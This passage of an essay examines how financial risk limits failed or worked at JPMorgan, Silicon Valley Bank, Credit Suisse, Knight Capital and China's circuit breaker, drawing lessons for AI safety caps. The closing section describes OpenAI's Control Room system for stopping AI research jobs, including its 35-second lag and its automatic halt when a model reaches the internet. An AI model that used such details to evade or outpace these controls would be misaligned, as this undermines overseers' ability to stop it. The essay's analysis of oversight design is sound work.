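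The bank had treated its cash reserves in much the same way. When it failed its own tests of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals, it adopted easier assumptions for the tests. Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the review's finding that in both cases the bank acted "to reduce how these risks were measured". The bank also removed hedges that would have gained value as rates rose, because it was more worried about the effect of falling rates on its profits.

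Rates then rose by more than four percentage points in a year. On March 8, 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day and had asked for another $100 billion by the following morning, when regulators closed the bank. Together the two came to about 85 percent of its deposits. The duration figure describes gradual withdrawals, so a sudden run doesn't by itself refute the April assumption. But deposits had already been shrinking for most of 2022, as technology companies spent their cash.

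### Were the limits badly designed?

JPMorgan's task force partly blamed the limits, which applied to the CIO as a whole and did not restrict the size or concentration of the synthetic credit portfolio. VaR was also a poor measure of this risk because it assumes a quick exit, and the CIO held so much of some contracts that it couldn't sell quickly without moving the price against itself. Even the old model's figure of $132 million gave little indication of a loss in the billions, although it was meant to cover only a single day.

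The Federal Reserve makes a similar criticism of Silicon Valley Bank, finding that the measures the bank's board had chosen gave "limited visibility" of its weaknesses. Management focused on short-run profits, and a bank's projected interest income for the next year can look healthy even when its long-term bonds are about to lose a lot of value.

These are real faults, but they would explain the outcome better if the limits had given no warning. JPMorgan's limit was breached in the third week of January, before most of the damage, and Silicon Valley Bank's had been breached for years. A limit on the size of the synthetic credit portfolio would have been a good addition, but it would have helped only if the CIO had obeyed it, and the CIO was already disregarding other limits.

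The more serious design fault was that neither bank had a rule forcing it to reduce the risk by a certain date after a breach. At JPMorgan, the people who discussed a breach could end it by selling, raising the limit or changing the model, and only selling cost the traders money.

### Did the banks believe their new models?

There is decent evidence that at least some people at JPMorgan believed the new model was more accurate. Work on it began in 2011, and its author submitted the method for approval that November, about two months before the breach. The traders had complained for some time that the old model overstated their risk. Old models do sometimes overstate risk, and a bank needs to be able to replace one that does. The task force treated the wrong denominator in the new model's formula as a mistake, and someone committing fraud would probably have chosen an error that was harder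 to find.

These two cases are known because they ended badly. Banks revise their risk models all the time, and a revision that correctly lowers a risk figure doesn't prompt a Senate investigation. We therefore can't tell from JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank how often a convenient new model is a bad one.

Good faith doesn't seem to be a full explanation, because JPMorgan treated welcome and unwelcome numbers differently. In late February, another of the bank's models estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a very bad year. A senior risk manager at the CIO dismissed the results as "garbage", and staff began looking for what was wrong with the calculation. The loss turned out to be $6.2 billion, though the close match may be partly luck. By contrast, the bank put the new VaR model into use with little testing against past results, because the CIO said it didn't have the data.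 The reviewers knew about the manual spreadsheets but approved the model anyway, after the CIO had pressed them to hurry. If an error had doubled the VaR, the bank would probably have caught it within a week.

This sort of selection produces a bias even if nobody falsifies anything. Suppose the true VaR is $100 million and any reasonable model is equally likely to estimate it at $80 million or $120 million, so that a single model is right on average. If a desk can try two independent models and keep the lower figure, it gets $80 million three times out of four, and the average falls to $90 million. With five models the average is about $81 million, and the desk can hold almost a quarter more risk than its limit was meant to allow. An AI developer that can choose among several versions of a capability test has the same opportunity.

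Silicon Valley Bank's changes also all made its risks look smaller. If the bank had only been improving its models, some changes should have made its risks look larger, and there would be no particular reason for the changes to follow a breach or a failed test.

### Who controlled the measurement

The best explanation for both banks is that the people whom the limit constrained also controlled the measurement. The author of JPMorgan's model worked in the CIO, and the traders' side of the office had asked for the model. The traders set the prices, and the small group that checked those prices belonged to the CIO's own finance staff. The CIO's risk staff requested the higher limit. At Silicon Valley Bank, the managers who would have had to sell bonds or pay for hedges could instead revise an assumption in their own model. The bank also had no chief risk officer for much of 2022. This can happen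 without bad intentions if the people under the limit look harder for reasons to lower the risk figure than for reasons to raise it.

If a company undercounts its risk enough, its limit has no effect, as with the uncounted users in the cap model. This may even be worse than having no limit, because people elsewhere in the company see a figure under the limit and stop checking the risk.

JPMorgan's case also shows that outside reviewers are only a partial remedy. The Model Review Group didn't belong to the CIO, but it relied on the CIO for data and felt its deadline. Dimon, too, was outside the CIO and approved the higher limit within days. Independent staff are much less useful if they have to take their numbers from the people they are checking. (Bank regulators have a further check, which is to compare a VaR model's past estimates with the losses that followed.)

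A bank could make the manoeuvre harder by separating a change of model from a change in permitted risk. When a new model halves the VaR of an unchanged portfolio, the bank can halve the limit as well. The traders then have as much room as before, and anyone who thinks they should have more must argue for it openly. Alternatively, the bank can run both models side by side for a few months and apply the limit to the higher figure. Under that rule, JPMorgan's CIO would have remained in breach through February and March, when the portfolio was growing fastest. The drawback is that a desk whose old model really was too strict has to wait.

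Without such a rule, a change of measurement is harder for outsiders to notice than a waiver or a rewrite, because the text of the limit stays the same and the company is under it. JPMorgan's investors learned of the new model only when the bank withdrew it.

Who did the measuring also matters for the evidence on JPMorgan. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan’s London Whale review*, called the bank's task force report an "inside job", noting that its views on Dimon's responsibility matched the conclusions Dimon had already reached. The report is more trustworthy on the spreadsheets, where it embarrasses the bank, than on how much blame senior managers deserve. The Senate subcommittee, which had no such stake, was much harsher. It concluded that the bank had mostly ignored breaches or ended them by raising the limit.

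### What the limits achieved

Both banks' limits worked as warnings. When JPMorgan breached its VaR limit in January 2012, the portfolio had lost at most about $100 million. If the traders' estimate was roughly right, reducing the portfolio then might have cost about $500 million, less than a tenth of what the bank eventually lost.

The limits also brought the problem to people who could have stopped it. The traders needed the chief executive's permission to keep exceeding the bank-wide limit. JPMorgan's main federal supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, received routine reports showing the breach and the new model's effect on VaR, but didn't follow them up. The trading stopped when Ina Drew, the head of the CIO, used her own discretion to order a halt on March 23, after heavy losses that month and about two months after the first warning.

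Silicon Valley Bank's warnings came even earlier. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* describes an internal supervisory report for the last quarter of 2021, which noted that the bank was over its own EVE limit. The Fed didn't begin raising rates until March 2022. In June 2022 another report listed the bank among those with the largest unrealised losses relative to their core capital, and it was bigger than any bank ranked above it. Yet its supervisors issued no formal finding on interest-rate risk until November. By April 2022, when the bank changed its assumption, bond prices had already fallen, so it could no longer avoid some of the loss. But most of the Fed's rate increases were still to come, and hedges bought then would have reduced the losses they caused.

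People also take a warning less seriously when it keeps recurring. Silicon Valley Bank had exceeded its limits on and off for about five years without obvious harm, and its long-dated bonds had helped profits for most of that time. By 2022 its managers had plenty of experience suggesting that they could tolerate a breach.

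## Limits that were exceeded and waived: Credit Suisse and Archegos

JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank got back under their limits by changing how they measured the risk, whereas Credit Suisse mostly let a client, Archegos Capital Management, stay over its limits. Archegos was in breach for most of a year while the bank kept giving it more time. Archegos defaulted in March 2021, and Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion.

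A special committee of Credit Suisse's directors hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate. The bank's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) draws on more than 80 interviews. The bank's systems had detected the danger, and people at several levels had seen the figures. The investigators found no fraud by staff and no shortage of controls.

### Swaps and margin

Archegos invested the personal fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. It was a client of Credit Suisse's *prime brokerage* business, which lends to investment funds and handles their trades. The bank asks for collateral, called *margin*, in case a fund fails to pay what it owes.

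Archegos did much of its borrowing through *total return swaps*, which let it bet on shares without owning them. To bet $100 million on a company at a 20 percent margin, it would give the bank $20 million. If the shares rose to $110 million, the bank would pay Archegos $10 million, and if they fell to $90 million, Archegos would pay the bank $10 million. Archegos would also pay interest. The bank usually buys the shares itself, so its gains and losses cancel out as long as the client pays. If the shares fall by 30 percent and the client can't pay, the bank loses $30 million but holds only $20 million of margin, so it is $10 million short. With a margin of 7.5 percent, it would be $22.5 million short.

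In 2019 Credit Suisse cut Archegos's margin on swaps from an average of 20 percent to 7.5 percent. The margin was also *static*, meaning the dollar amount stayed the same for the life of the swap. A $100 million position would require $7.5 million in margin. If the shares doubled, the same $7.5 million would cover a $200 million position, a rate of only 3.75 percent. The bank would also owe Archegos the $100 million gain, which Archegos could withdraw and use for more bets. With *dynamic* margin, a bank recalculates the requirement by formula as a position grows or becomes more concentrated.

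### The two limits

Credit Suisse's credit risk department, which was independent of the business side, set two limits for Archegos. One capped *potential exposure*, an estimate of how much the bank could lose if Archegos defaulted, after accounting for the margin Archegos had posted. Like value at risk, this estimate excluded the worst 5 percent of outcomes. From November 2019, this limit was $20 million.

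The other limit covered a severe crash. Staff calculated how much the bank would lose, beyond the client's margin, if shares fell by 30 percent in developed markets and 45 percent in Japan and emerging markets. The limit on this loss was $250 million. A client betting only on American shares could hold $2.5 billion of them before reaching the limit if margin was 20 percent, but only $1.1 billion if it was 7.5 percent.

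Prime Services Risk, a unit on the business side that also set margins, was responsible for keeping Archegos within these limits. From February 2020 its head was a sales manager who had looked after the Archegos account and had never worked in risk. The bank's rules required the credit department's approval for any trade that would take a client over its potential exposure limit, but the traders didn't check the limit before trading.

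### A year of breaches

Credit Suisse had agreed to the low margin because Archegos mostly used its swaps to bet on falling shares, which offset its other holdings. In early 2020 Archegos moved heavily towards bets on rising shares, but Credit Suisse kept the margin low.

| Date | Potential exposure (limit) | Scenario loss (limit) | What the bank did |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | $203m ($20m) | – | Asked the business side about the margin, which it was happy with |
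| July 2020 | – | $828m ($250m) | Discussed a new margin scheme but never introduced it |
| End of August 2020 | $395m ($20m) | $921m ($250m) | Switched to a milder scenario |
| Early January 2021 | $46m ($20m) | $352m ($250m) | Raised the limits to $50m and $500m |
| February 2021 | $529m ($50m) | About $1.4bn ($500m) | Asked for $750m more margin and accepted $500m |

Staff had some reason to doubt the potential exposure figures, because the bank had changed its model in January 2020 and data errors had inflated some results. Staff therefore relied more on the scenarios, but from mid-July 2020 the scenario loss exceeded its limit almost every week until the default. The potential exposure model did turn out to be poor, but it understated the risk, whereas staff had feared it was overstating it. On March 5, 2021, three weeks before the default, it put potential exposure at about $220,000.

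The milder scenario assumed a 20 percent fall in developed markets instead of 30 percent. With margin at 7.5 percent, a client could then hold $2 billion of American shares under the same $250 million limit, rather than $1.1 billion. Even under this scenario, Archegos was at nearly twice the limit.

On September 29 senior executives discussed Archegos at the first meeting of a new oversight committee. The bank had created the committee after losing $214 million on another fund, Malachite, which had brought in less than $7 million over the whole relationship. The committee asked the credit department to report any changes and decided to return to Archegos at a future meeting. It set no deadline for ending the breaches and didn't discuss Archegos again for more than five months.

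Days later the credit department asked for a waiver. Archegos's swaps were on the books of a British subsidiary, whose own limit for clients with Archegos's credit rating was $400 million. The loss under its test was $799 million, and the department proposed a temporary limit of $900 million. The *Final Notice* (2023) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's bank regulator, records that senior managers approved this the same day without hearing the British staff's reservations. The new limit was only $100 million below the limit for top-rated clearing houses. At the end of November the department asked for another month and got it the next morning. In December the bank moved Archegos to a second subsidiary with a standard limit of $800 million, which Archegos exceeded immediately.

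In January 2021 the credit department downgraded Archegos and recommended raising both its limits. The guideline for a fund with the new rating was a potential exposure of at most $10 million. The department proposed a limit of $50 million, just above Archegos's latest potential exposure of $46 million. By January 21, before the chief risk officer had approved the increase, the potential exposure was $213 million.

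### How the bank put off higher margin

By September 2020 Credit Suisse had the software to apply dynamic margin to swaps, but it didn't put Archegos on the list of clients that would move to it until February 2021. Its engineers then calculated that Archegos would owe another $3 billion under the rules that already applied to its ordinary share borrowing. The head of Prime Services Risk had an analyst draft less strict rules, which would have required $1.27 billion. The bank sent these to Archegos on February 24, and Archegos ignored them.

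The oversight committee met again on March 8. Archegos's positions at the bank had reached about $20 billion, four times those of the next largest swap client. The committee decided to move Archegos to dynamic margin within a couple of weeks, or to ask for $250 million if that failed. Nobody who attended could later explain how the committee had arrived at that figure, and the bank never collected the money. Between March 11 and 19, the bank paid Archegos $2.4 billion of earlier gains. The bank was contractually obliged to pay, but it could also have demanded more margin on three days' notice and didn't.

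Technical difficulty explains little of this delay, since Credit Suisse moved four clients to dynamic margin in the roughly six months before the default and 195 in the 90 days after it.

In the week of March 22, shares of the media company ViacomCBS, Archegos's largest holding, fell sharply. On March 24, Archegos told the bank that it couldn't meet the next day's margin call. That evening, the head of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer heard about the problem, and neither could recall hearing about it before.

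### What the client was worth

Credit Suisse earned about $16 million from Archegos in 2020, so the loss equalled more than 340 times that year's revenue. The business side expected to earn $40 million in 2021, but even at that rate, covering the loss would have taken nearly 140 years.

That comparison relies on hindsight, since nobody in 2020 was forecasting a loss of $5.5 billion. But the September committee had figures showing $9.7 million of revenue so far that year and a scenario loss of $921 million. Even if all the revenue had been profit, the client was worth having on those terms only if the chance of such a loss over the same months was below about 1 percent. The committee's papers gave the ratio of revenue to scenario loss. They also described Archegos's returns as highly volatile, and the credit department told the meeting that Archegos borrowed about twice as heavily as its peers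 and that its portfolio often rose or fell by 25 percent in a month. It is hard to see how anyone could have been confident that the risk was below 1 percent.

### Fear of losing the client

Competition with other banks influenced Archegos's margin from the start. In 2019 Archegos said another bank offered better terms, and Credit Suisse lowered its margin requirement to keep the business. When the credit department asked for the temporary limit in October 2020, it listed the client's other banks and warned that a sudden margin increase could cause "irreversible damage to the client relationship". In February 2021 the department wanted another $1 billion of margin, and the head of Prime Services Risk replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business".

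By then Credit Suisse's rivals had stricter margin requirements. In April 2020 Archegos described Credit Suisse's margins as "pretty good" compared with other banks', and in October it said Credit Suisse was the only one of its banks still using static margin on swaps alone. The head of Prime Services Risk believed the others charged 15 to 20 percent, while Credit Suisse's average never reached 10. By his estimate, the bank could have raised its margins by half without exceeding theirs. An AI company whose rival really is about to launch has a better excuse for relaxing its limits than Credit Suisse did.

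If Credit Suisse had enforced its limits, Archegos might have moved some of its positions elsewhere, which would have reduced the bank's exposure as the limits intended. The staff treated the lost business as a reason not to enforce them, but a bank that sets a limit on a client has already decided to turn down some of that client's business.

### The race to sell

On March 25 Archegos told its banks that it had $120 billion of positions and $9 to $10 billion of its own money left. It asked them to hold off while it sold gradually, and they refused. The banks held many of the same shares, so each bank's sales lowered the price for the others. They might have lost less as a group by selling slowly, but any one bank did better by selling first.

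Goldman Sachs organised large sales the next morning. Credit Suisse joined some of them and sold just over $3 billion of shares that day, when its total exposure was about $17 billion. On Saturday the banks discussed coordinating their sales. Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Deutsche Bank declined, while Credit Suisse, UBS and Nomura agreed. Credit Suisse was still selling in mid-April.

Goldman Sachs, Deutsche Bank and Wells Fargo reported immaterial losses. Morgan Stanley lost about $1 billion, UBS $774 million and Nomura $2.9 billion. Hetzner (2021) reported that Credit Suisse bore just over half of the roughly $10 billion total. Selling early probably helped, but it can't fully explain the differences, because Morgan Stanley refused to coordinate and still lost more than UBS. Each bank's position size and the margin it held also mattered. The investigators declined to guess whether Credit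 Suisse could have reduced its loss by acting differently in the final weeks.

More margin would have protected Credit Suisse without a race to sell. The $3 billion that the engineers calculated in February would have covered more than half the loss, and Archegos was reporting $6.6 billion in cash and spare margin at the time.

### Each extension had its reasons

Credit Suisse had decent reasons to be patient with Archegos in autumn 2020. Archegos had met every margin call, even during the market crash that spring. It held shares in large companies, which are normally easy to sell. It had moved $500 million of the shares that were harder to sell to another bank and was adding bets against the market. Credit Suisse could end the swaps on any day, and each extension was short.

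But staff kept using these reasons after they had weakened. Archegos had once estimated that it could sell its portfolio within days, but by January 2021 its estimate was two weeks to a month. The bets against the market improved the scenario figures because all shares fell together in the test. They gave little protection against a fall in the few companies Archegos had bet on, which is what happened.

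Staff also relied on the bank's right to demand more margin, citing it in 2019, October 2020 and January 2021. Yet the business side called this right a "nuclear" option and never seriously considered using it. In February the credit department's director of hedge funds asked what the right was for if the bank wouldn't use it against an unwilling client. The bank had counted its own discretion as a safeguard, but such discretion offers little protection if nobody is willing to upset the client.

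Nobody was responsible for Credit Suisse's total exposure to Archegos. The two co-heads of the prime brokerage business each said that American swap clients were not his responsibility. The traders left credit risk to Prime Services Risk. Members of the oversight committee tended to speak only about their own clients, and neither co-head was a member. The executive who approved the British subsidiary's temporary limit was also chief risk officer of the whole investment bank and co-chair of the committee, so the subsidiary provided no independent check. The board's papers mentioned Archegos once, on page 47 of an appendix.

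American rules required a board or chief executive to review quarterly reports on the swap business's risks. The trade press article *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse’s Archegos mess* points out that the investigators didn't discuss this duty. Since directors commissioned the investigation, its account of the staff's failures is probably more complete than its account of who should have been supervising them.

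The people involved faced no consequences at the time for granting an extension. After the default, the bank penalised 23 people, dismissing nine of them, and in 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the two subsidiaries £87 million. Those penalties depended on the disaster happening, whereas in the cap model the penalty applies whenever executives exceed the cap, whether or not harm follows.

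### The defence of flexible limits

Most breaches of credit limits don't end in a default like Archegos's. In October 2020 Credit Suisse's internal auditors reported 1,004 open breaches in the part of the bank they examined. New trades or changes in collateral had caused 180 of them, which had been open for an average of 47 days. Market movements had caused the other 824, which had been open for an average of 100 days. If the bank had cut off all these clients, it would have lost a great deal of business to avoid very few defaults.

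Archegos's earlier breaches had given Credit Suisse reason to tolerate new ones. In late 2017 Archegos exceeded a threshold for how one-sided its portfolio could be, but it was back under the threshold by June 2018, with no harm done. In 2018 its scenario exposure was calculated at $521 million, against a limit of $250 million, but the calculation had left out swaps that offset the risk.

Strict enforcement can also cause the default it is meant to guard against. If several banks raise margin at once, the client may have to sell, which pushes prices down further. A Credit Suisse analyst warned of this in February 2021. More recently, the hedge fund Situational Awareness unwound after steep losses and demands for more collateral from Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Veteran's Hedge Fund Implodes After Wall Street Banks Reduce AI Bet* (2026).

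Archegos also seems to have misled its banks, and a US court later sentenced Hwang to 18 years in prison on charges that included fraud. That excuses Credit Suisse only partly at best, because the investigators concluded that the bank had ample information to act on long before the final week.

These arguments justify tolerating small, brief breaches, but not a client at 25 times its limit, as Archegos was in August 2020. A bank can define the tolerable breaches in advance with an escape clause, such as one that lets a client exceed its limit by up to 20 percent for ten days if market movements caused the breach. Staff would then not need waivers for harmless breaches, so a waiver request would be unusual enough to get attention.

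### What the investigators recommended

The investigators accepted that some breaches are justifiable, but wrote that banks should not tolerate "repeated, extended, and significant" ones. They recommended "concrete, non-discretionary parameters", based on a breach's size and age, for reporting it to more senior people, with severe discipline for anyone who ignored them. Under a rule Credit Suisse was already introducing, breaches of the potential exposure limit above $10 million would go to the executive board if staff had not fixed them within five days, and then to the board's risk committee. Under that rule, Archegos's breaches would probably have reached the executive board in April 2020, eleven months before it defaulted.

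A rule of this kind specifies who must be told about a breach, but those people can still waive it, as Jamie Dimon did at JPMorgan. Senior executives may also stop paying attention if too many breaches reach them, which was a real possibility with 1,004 open at once.

The bank also capped the total size of a client's positions, set minimum margins and moved its American swap clients to dynamic margin. Dynamic margin removes more of the discretion, because a formula sets the amount and nobody has to decide whether to risk offending the client. But it isn't sufficient. If Archegos described its other banks accurately, Nomura was already using some form of dynamic margin and still lost $2.9 billion. A margin formula also leaves out any of the same shares that the client holds through other banks, unless the client discloses them.

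## Automatic stops: Knight Capital and China's stock market

People at JPMorgan and Credit Suisse received warnings and chose to wait. A kill threshold removes that choice by stopping the system automatically. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, had no such threshold on the system that nearly bankrupted it in 2012. China's stock exchanges had one in January 2016 but dropped it after four trading days because it seemed to worsen a fall in prices.

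### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, a router called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, SMARS might send orders for 100 at a time until it had bought them all.

The router still contained an old program called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to determine when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the router and didn't retest Power Peg. If anything switched the program on again, it would keep sending orders after the customer's order was complete.

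In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange planned to open a new trading programme for small investors on August 1. Knight wrote code to let its customers take part, and reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the error to the installation. Starting on July 27, Knight put the new code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. Nobody checked his work, and no written procedure required a check. Installing the code in stages probably revealed little, since the orders that used the switch were for a programme that hadn't opened yet.

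At 8:01 a.m. on August 1, one of Knight's systems began sending staff automatic emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, staff didn't usually read them, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which bought and sold without stopping. Senior staff saw a large position growing in an account for trades Knight's systems couldn't match to a customer's order. But the account collected trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. The technology team searched for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. At one point they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made those servers run Power Peg as well.

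Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes. By then, the router had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. These positions lost more than $460 million and nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Knight merged with another trading firm less than a year later.

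### A limit that wasn't connected to anything

Knight did have a $2 million limit on the account where the shares piled up. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so the account would have passed its limit about a second after the trouble started. By the end, the positions were more than 3,000 times the limit. If losses had grown in proportion, stopping after one minute would have kept them to about $10 million.

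But the limit didn't stop any orders. Knight's main risk-monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades had happened. It gave no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. It also lagged when trading was heavy. A separate control blocked orders at prices too far from the market, but it didn't apply to orders that arrived before the opening, as these 212 had.

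An SEC regulation already required more than this. Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange and had applied to Knight since 2011. These brokers must have controls reasonably designed to prevent erroneous or duplicate orders and orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold. They must review the controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule. Brokers choose their own thresholds, much as AI companies do in their safety frameworks, but the controls must be able to block an order that would exceed a threshold.

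Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm complied with the rule. They mostly listed the controls Knight already had and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply, which is weaker than stating that it complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting mistake and that he hadn't noticed it.

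Knight had also had a smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote real prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. One of its trading groups had some strategies that shut down when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, so the firm knew how to build an automatic stop.

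Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC suggested, with the benefit of hindsight, that a simple double-check could have prevented everything. The case for an automatic limit depends less on hindsight, because people could know that a router shouldn't be able to buy billions of dollars of shares without permission even if they didn't foresee the missed server or the missing counter.

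### China's four-day circuit breaker

A *market-wide circuit breaker* halts trading in all shares when an index falls a set percentage below the previous day's close. China introduced one after its stock market crashed in 2015, and its first day in operation was January 4, 2016. Trading would stop for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved by 5 percent, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7 percent.

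The index fell 5 percent that afternoon. After the 15-minute halt, the loss reached 7 percent within a few minutes, and the exchanges closed. On January 7 the index fell 5 percent within about 15 minutes of the opening. When trading resumed, the loss reached 7 percent in a minute or two, so the market was open for trading for less than 20 minutes that day. The China Securities Regulatory Commission suspended the circuit breaker that evening. It maintained that the halts weren't the main cause of the fall, but acknowledged a "magnet effect" and judged that the breaker was doing more harm than good.

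The *magnet effect* is the tendency of prices to move faster towards a threshold as they get closer to it. An investor who might need cash today worries that the market will close before she can sell, so she sells early, at a price she would otherwise have refused. Her sale pushes the index down, which brings the halt closer and gives the next investor a stronger reason to sell. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam formalized this argument in 1994.

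Suppose a fund has to raise cash by the end of the day. It expects to get a price 1 percent better if it waits until the afternoon, but if the market closes before it sells, it must borrow at a cost of 5 percent. If *q* is the chance of an early close, waiting is worthwhile only when 1 × (1 − *q*) is greater than 5 × *q*, so the fund should sell immediately if *q* is above one in six.

After the first Chinese halt, *q* was probably far above that, because a further fall of two percentage points would close the market for the day. If prices follow a random walk with a standard deviation of three points over the rest of the session, they will fall that far at some stage about half the time, even if nobody is rushing to sell. So the market may have closed simply because the thresholds were too close together. That can't easily explain a fall of two points in a minute or two, but investors may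 also have decided to sell during the halt and sent their orders all at once when it ended.

### Testing the magnet effect

Two days of trading in China are too few to distinguish a magnet effect from ordinary panic. Chinese investors had other reasons to sell that week, including weak manufacturing figures, a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. Prices also kept falling for most of January after regulators suspended the circuit breaker.

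Taiwan offers a better test because it limited each stock's daily price movement, so there were many more cases to study. Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay, in *The magnet effect of price limits* (2003), used five-minute price changes from the Taiwan Stock Exchange in 1998 and 1999, when a stock could move at most 7 percent a day. A stock that has risen a lot may keep rising for reasons unrelated to the limit, so they used a statistical model that allowed for each stock's recent movements and changing volatility. They then checked whether prices near the limit moved towards it faster than the model predicted.

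They found strong evidence that prices accelerate towards the upper limit but only weak evidence that they do so towards the lower one. That supports the general idea more than the usual account of China, where prices were falling. A limit on one stock also leaves investors free to sell others, whereas a market-wide halt stops them from selling any, so the effect could well be stronger under a market-wide halt.

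### The American halts of March 2020

The United States adopted market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of 1987. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 percent and again when it falls 13 percent, and it stops for the rest of the day at 20 percent. Trading halted at the first threshold four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, but never at the second.

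An earlier American circuit breaker had worked much more like China's. On October 27, 1997, a 350-point fall in the Dow Jones index, about 4.5 percent, stopped trading for half an hour. When trading resumed, the index fell another 200 points in less than half an hour, and the exchange closed early. Regulators widened the thresholds the next year.

| Date | First halt | Next threshold | Fall by the close |
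|---|---|---|---|
| October 27, 1997 (US) | 4.5% | 7.1% | 7.2% |
| January 4, 2016 (China) | 5% | 7% | About 7% |
| January 7, 2016 (China) | 5% | 7% | About 7% |
| March 9, 2020 (US) | 7% | 13% | 7.6% |
| March 12, 2020 (US) | 7% | 13% | 9.5% |
| March 16, 2020 (US) | 7% | 13% | 12.0% |
| March 18, 2020 (US) | 7% | 13% | 5.2% |

The wider gap plausibly explains the difference. Under the same random walk as before, another fall of six points happens only about one time in 22. In 2020 such a fall would have led to another 15-minute halt rather than a closed market, so investors had little reason to rush to sell. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market and that the thresholds should stay as they were. Its members had designed the system or operated under it, so they weren't neutral judges, but the prices are consistent with their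 view.

The comparison has limits too. Three of the four American halts came within minutes of the opening, which left little time for a magnet effect to build beforehand, so they are mostly evidence of what happened after a halt. The US central bank was also intervening heavily that month, and China had far more individual investors.

### What a kill threshold needs

Software like SMARS can't anticipate a limit and rush to trade before reaching it, but investors can. This is Kydland and Prescott's distinction between a game against nature and a game against people, and it affects how tight a limit can safely be. Knight could have set a very tight limit on its router with little downside, whereas the Chinese regulator's tight limit gave investors a reason to sell.

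An automatic stop needs a fast, reliable signal. At Knight, comparing the orders entering the router with those leaving it would have been enough, since 212 were going in and millions were coming out. The 97 emails were early and accurate, but staff had no reason to treat them as a warning.

False alarms matter as well. Suppose an AI company runs 50,000 jobs a day, its monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000 of them, and one job a week is dangerous. The monitor will stop 35 harmless jobs for each dangerous one, and researchers will soon ask for a way around it. A company can reserve automatic stops for signals that are rarely wrong and send less reliable ones to a person.

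That person needs the authority to act without a meeting. Knight's technicians had no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so they tried to repair it while it was trading. Knight was losing about $10 million a minute, so a ten-minute discussion would have cost it about $100 million. Giving the technicians this authority would have been easier if they could stop only SMARS, which accounted for roughly 1 percent of US trading, and leave Knight's other business running.

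The operator also has to know of a safe state to stop in. Engineers often respond to a bad update by restoring the previous version, but at Knight that version was the dangerous one. The safe state was to be disconnected from the market, though Knight would still have held whatever it had already bought. A closed stock market isn't a safe state for an investor who needs cash, so the prospect of a closure can cause selling.

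Restarting needs its own rule, because work piles up during a stop. Such a backlog caused a small outage at OpenAI, in the systems that assign computing power to its models. A circuit breaker had paused some of the scheduling, but other software kept queuing changes based on out-of-date information. When the breaker was released, all the changes ran at once and took several model-serving systems offline, disrupting service for about 30 minutes. OpenAI should have cleared or rechecked the queue first. Stock exchanges do something similar when they reopen with an auction that matches waiting orders at a single price.

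### Stopping AI workloads

In November 2026, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping models in its research. The system, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*, connects all the company's research jobs that run a model, including those that train and test AI agents. It can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job.

A job must repeatedly request more model output from OpenAI's servers, which check each time whether it still has permission. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room, and the servers reject its next request. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the servers store permissions temporarily instead of looking them up for each request, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. At Knight's average rate of loss, 35 seconds would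 have cost about $6 million.

This design avoids some of Knight's problems. The stop works on the servers, so it doesn't depend on each researcher remembering to build one into a program. It can also end one job and leave the rest running. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests from the jobs it protects until it is working again. At Knight, by contrast, trading continued while the monitoring tool fell behind. The protection against a Control Room failure covers all of OpenAI's research on its most advanced models, and the company is extending it to other research.

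Some stops no longer need a human decision. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without internet access, and if its monitors detect that one has reached the internet, the system pages the security team and stops the job automatically. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) gives these details from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18. Internet access is a good trigger for an automatic stop because, in a training job that is supposed to be offline, it means something has gone wrong.

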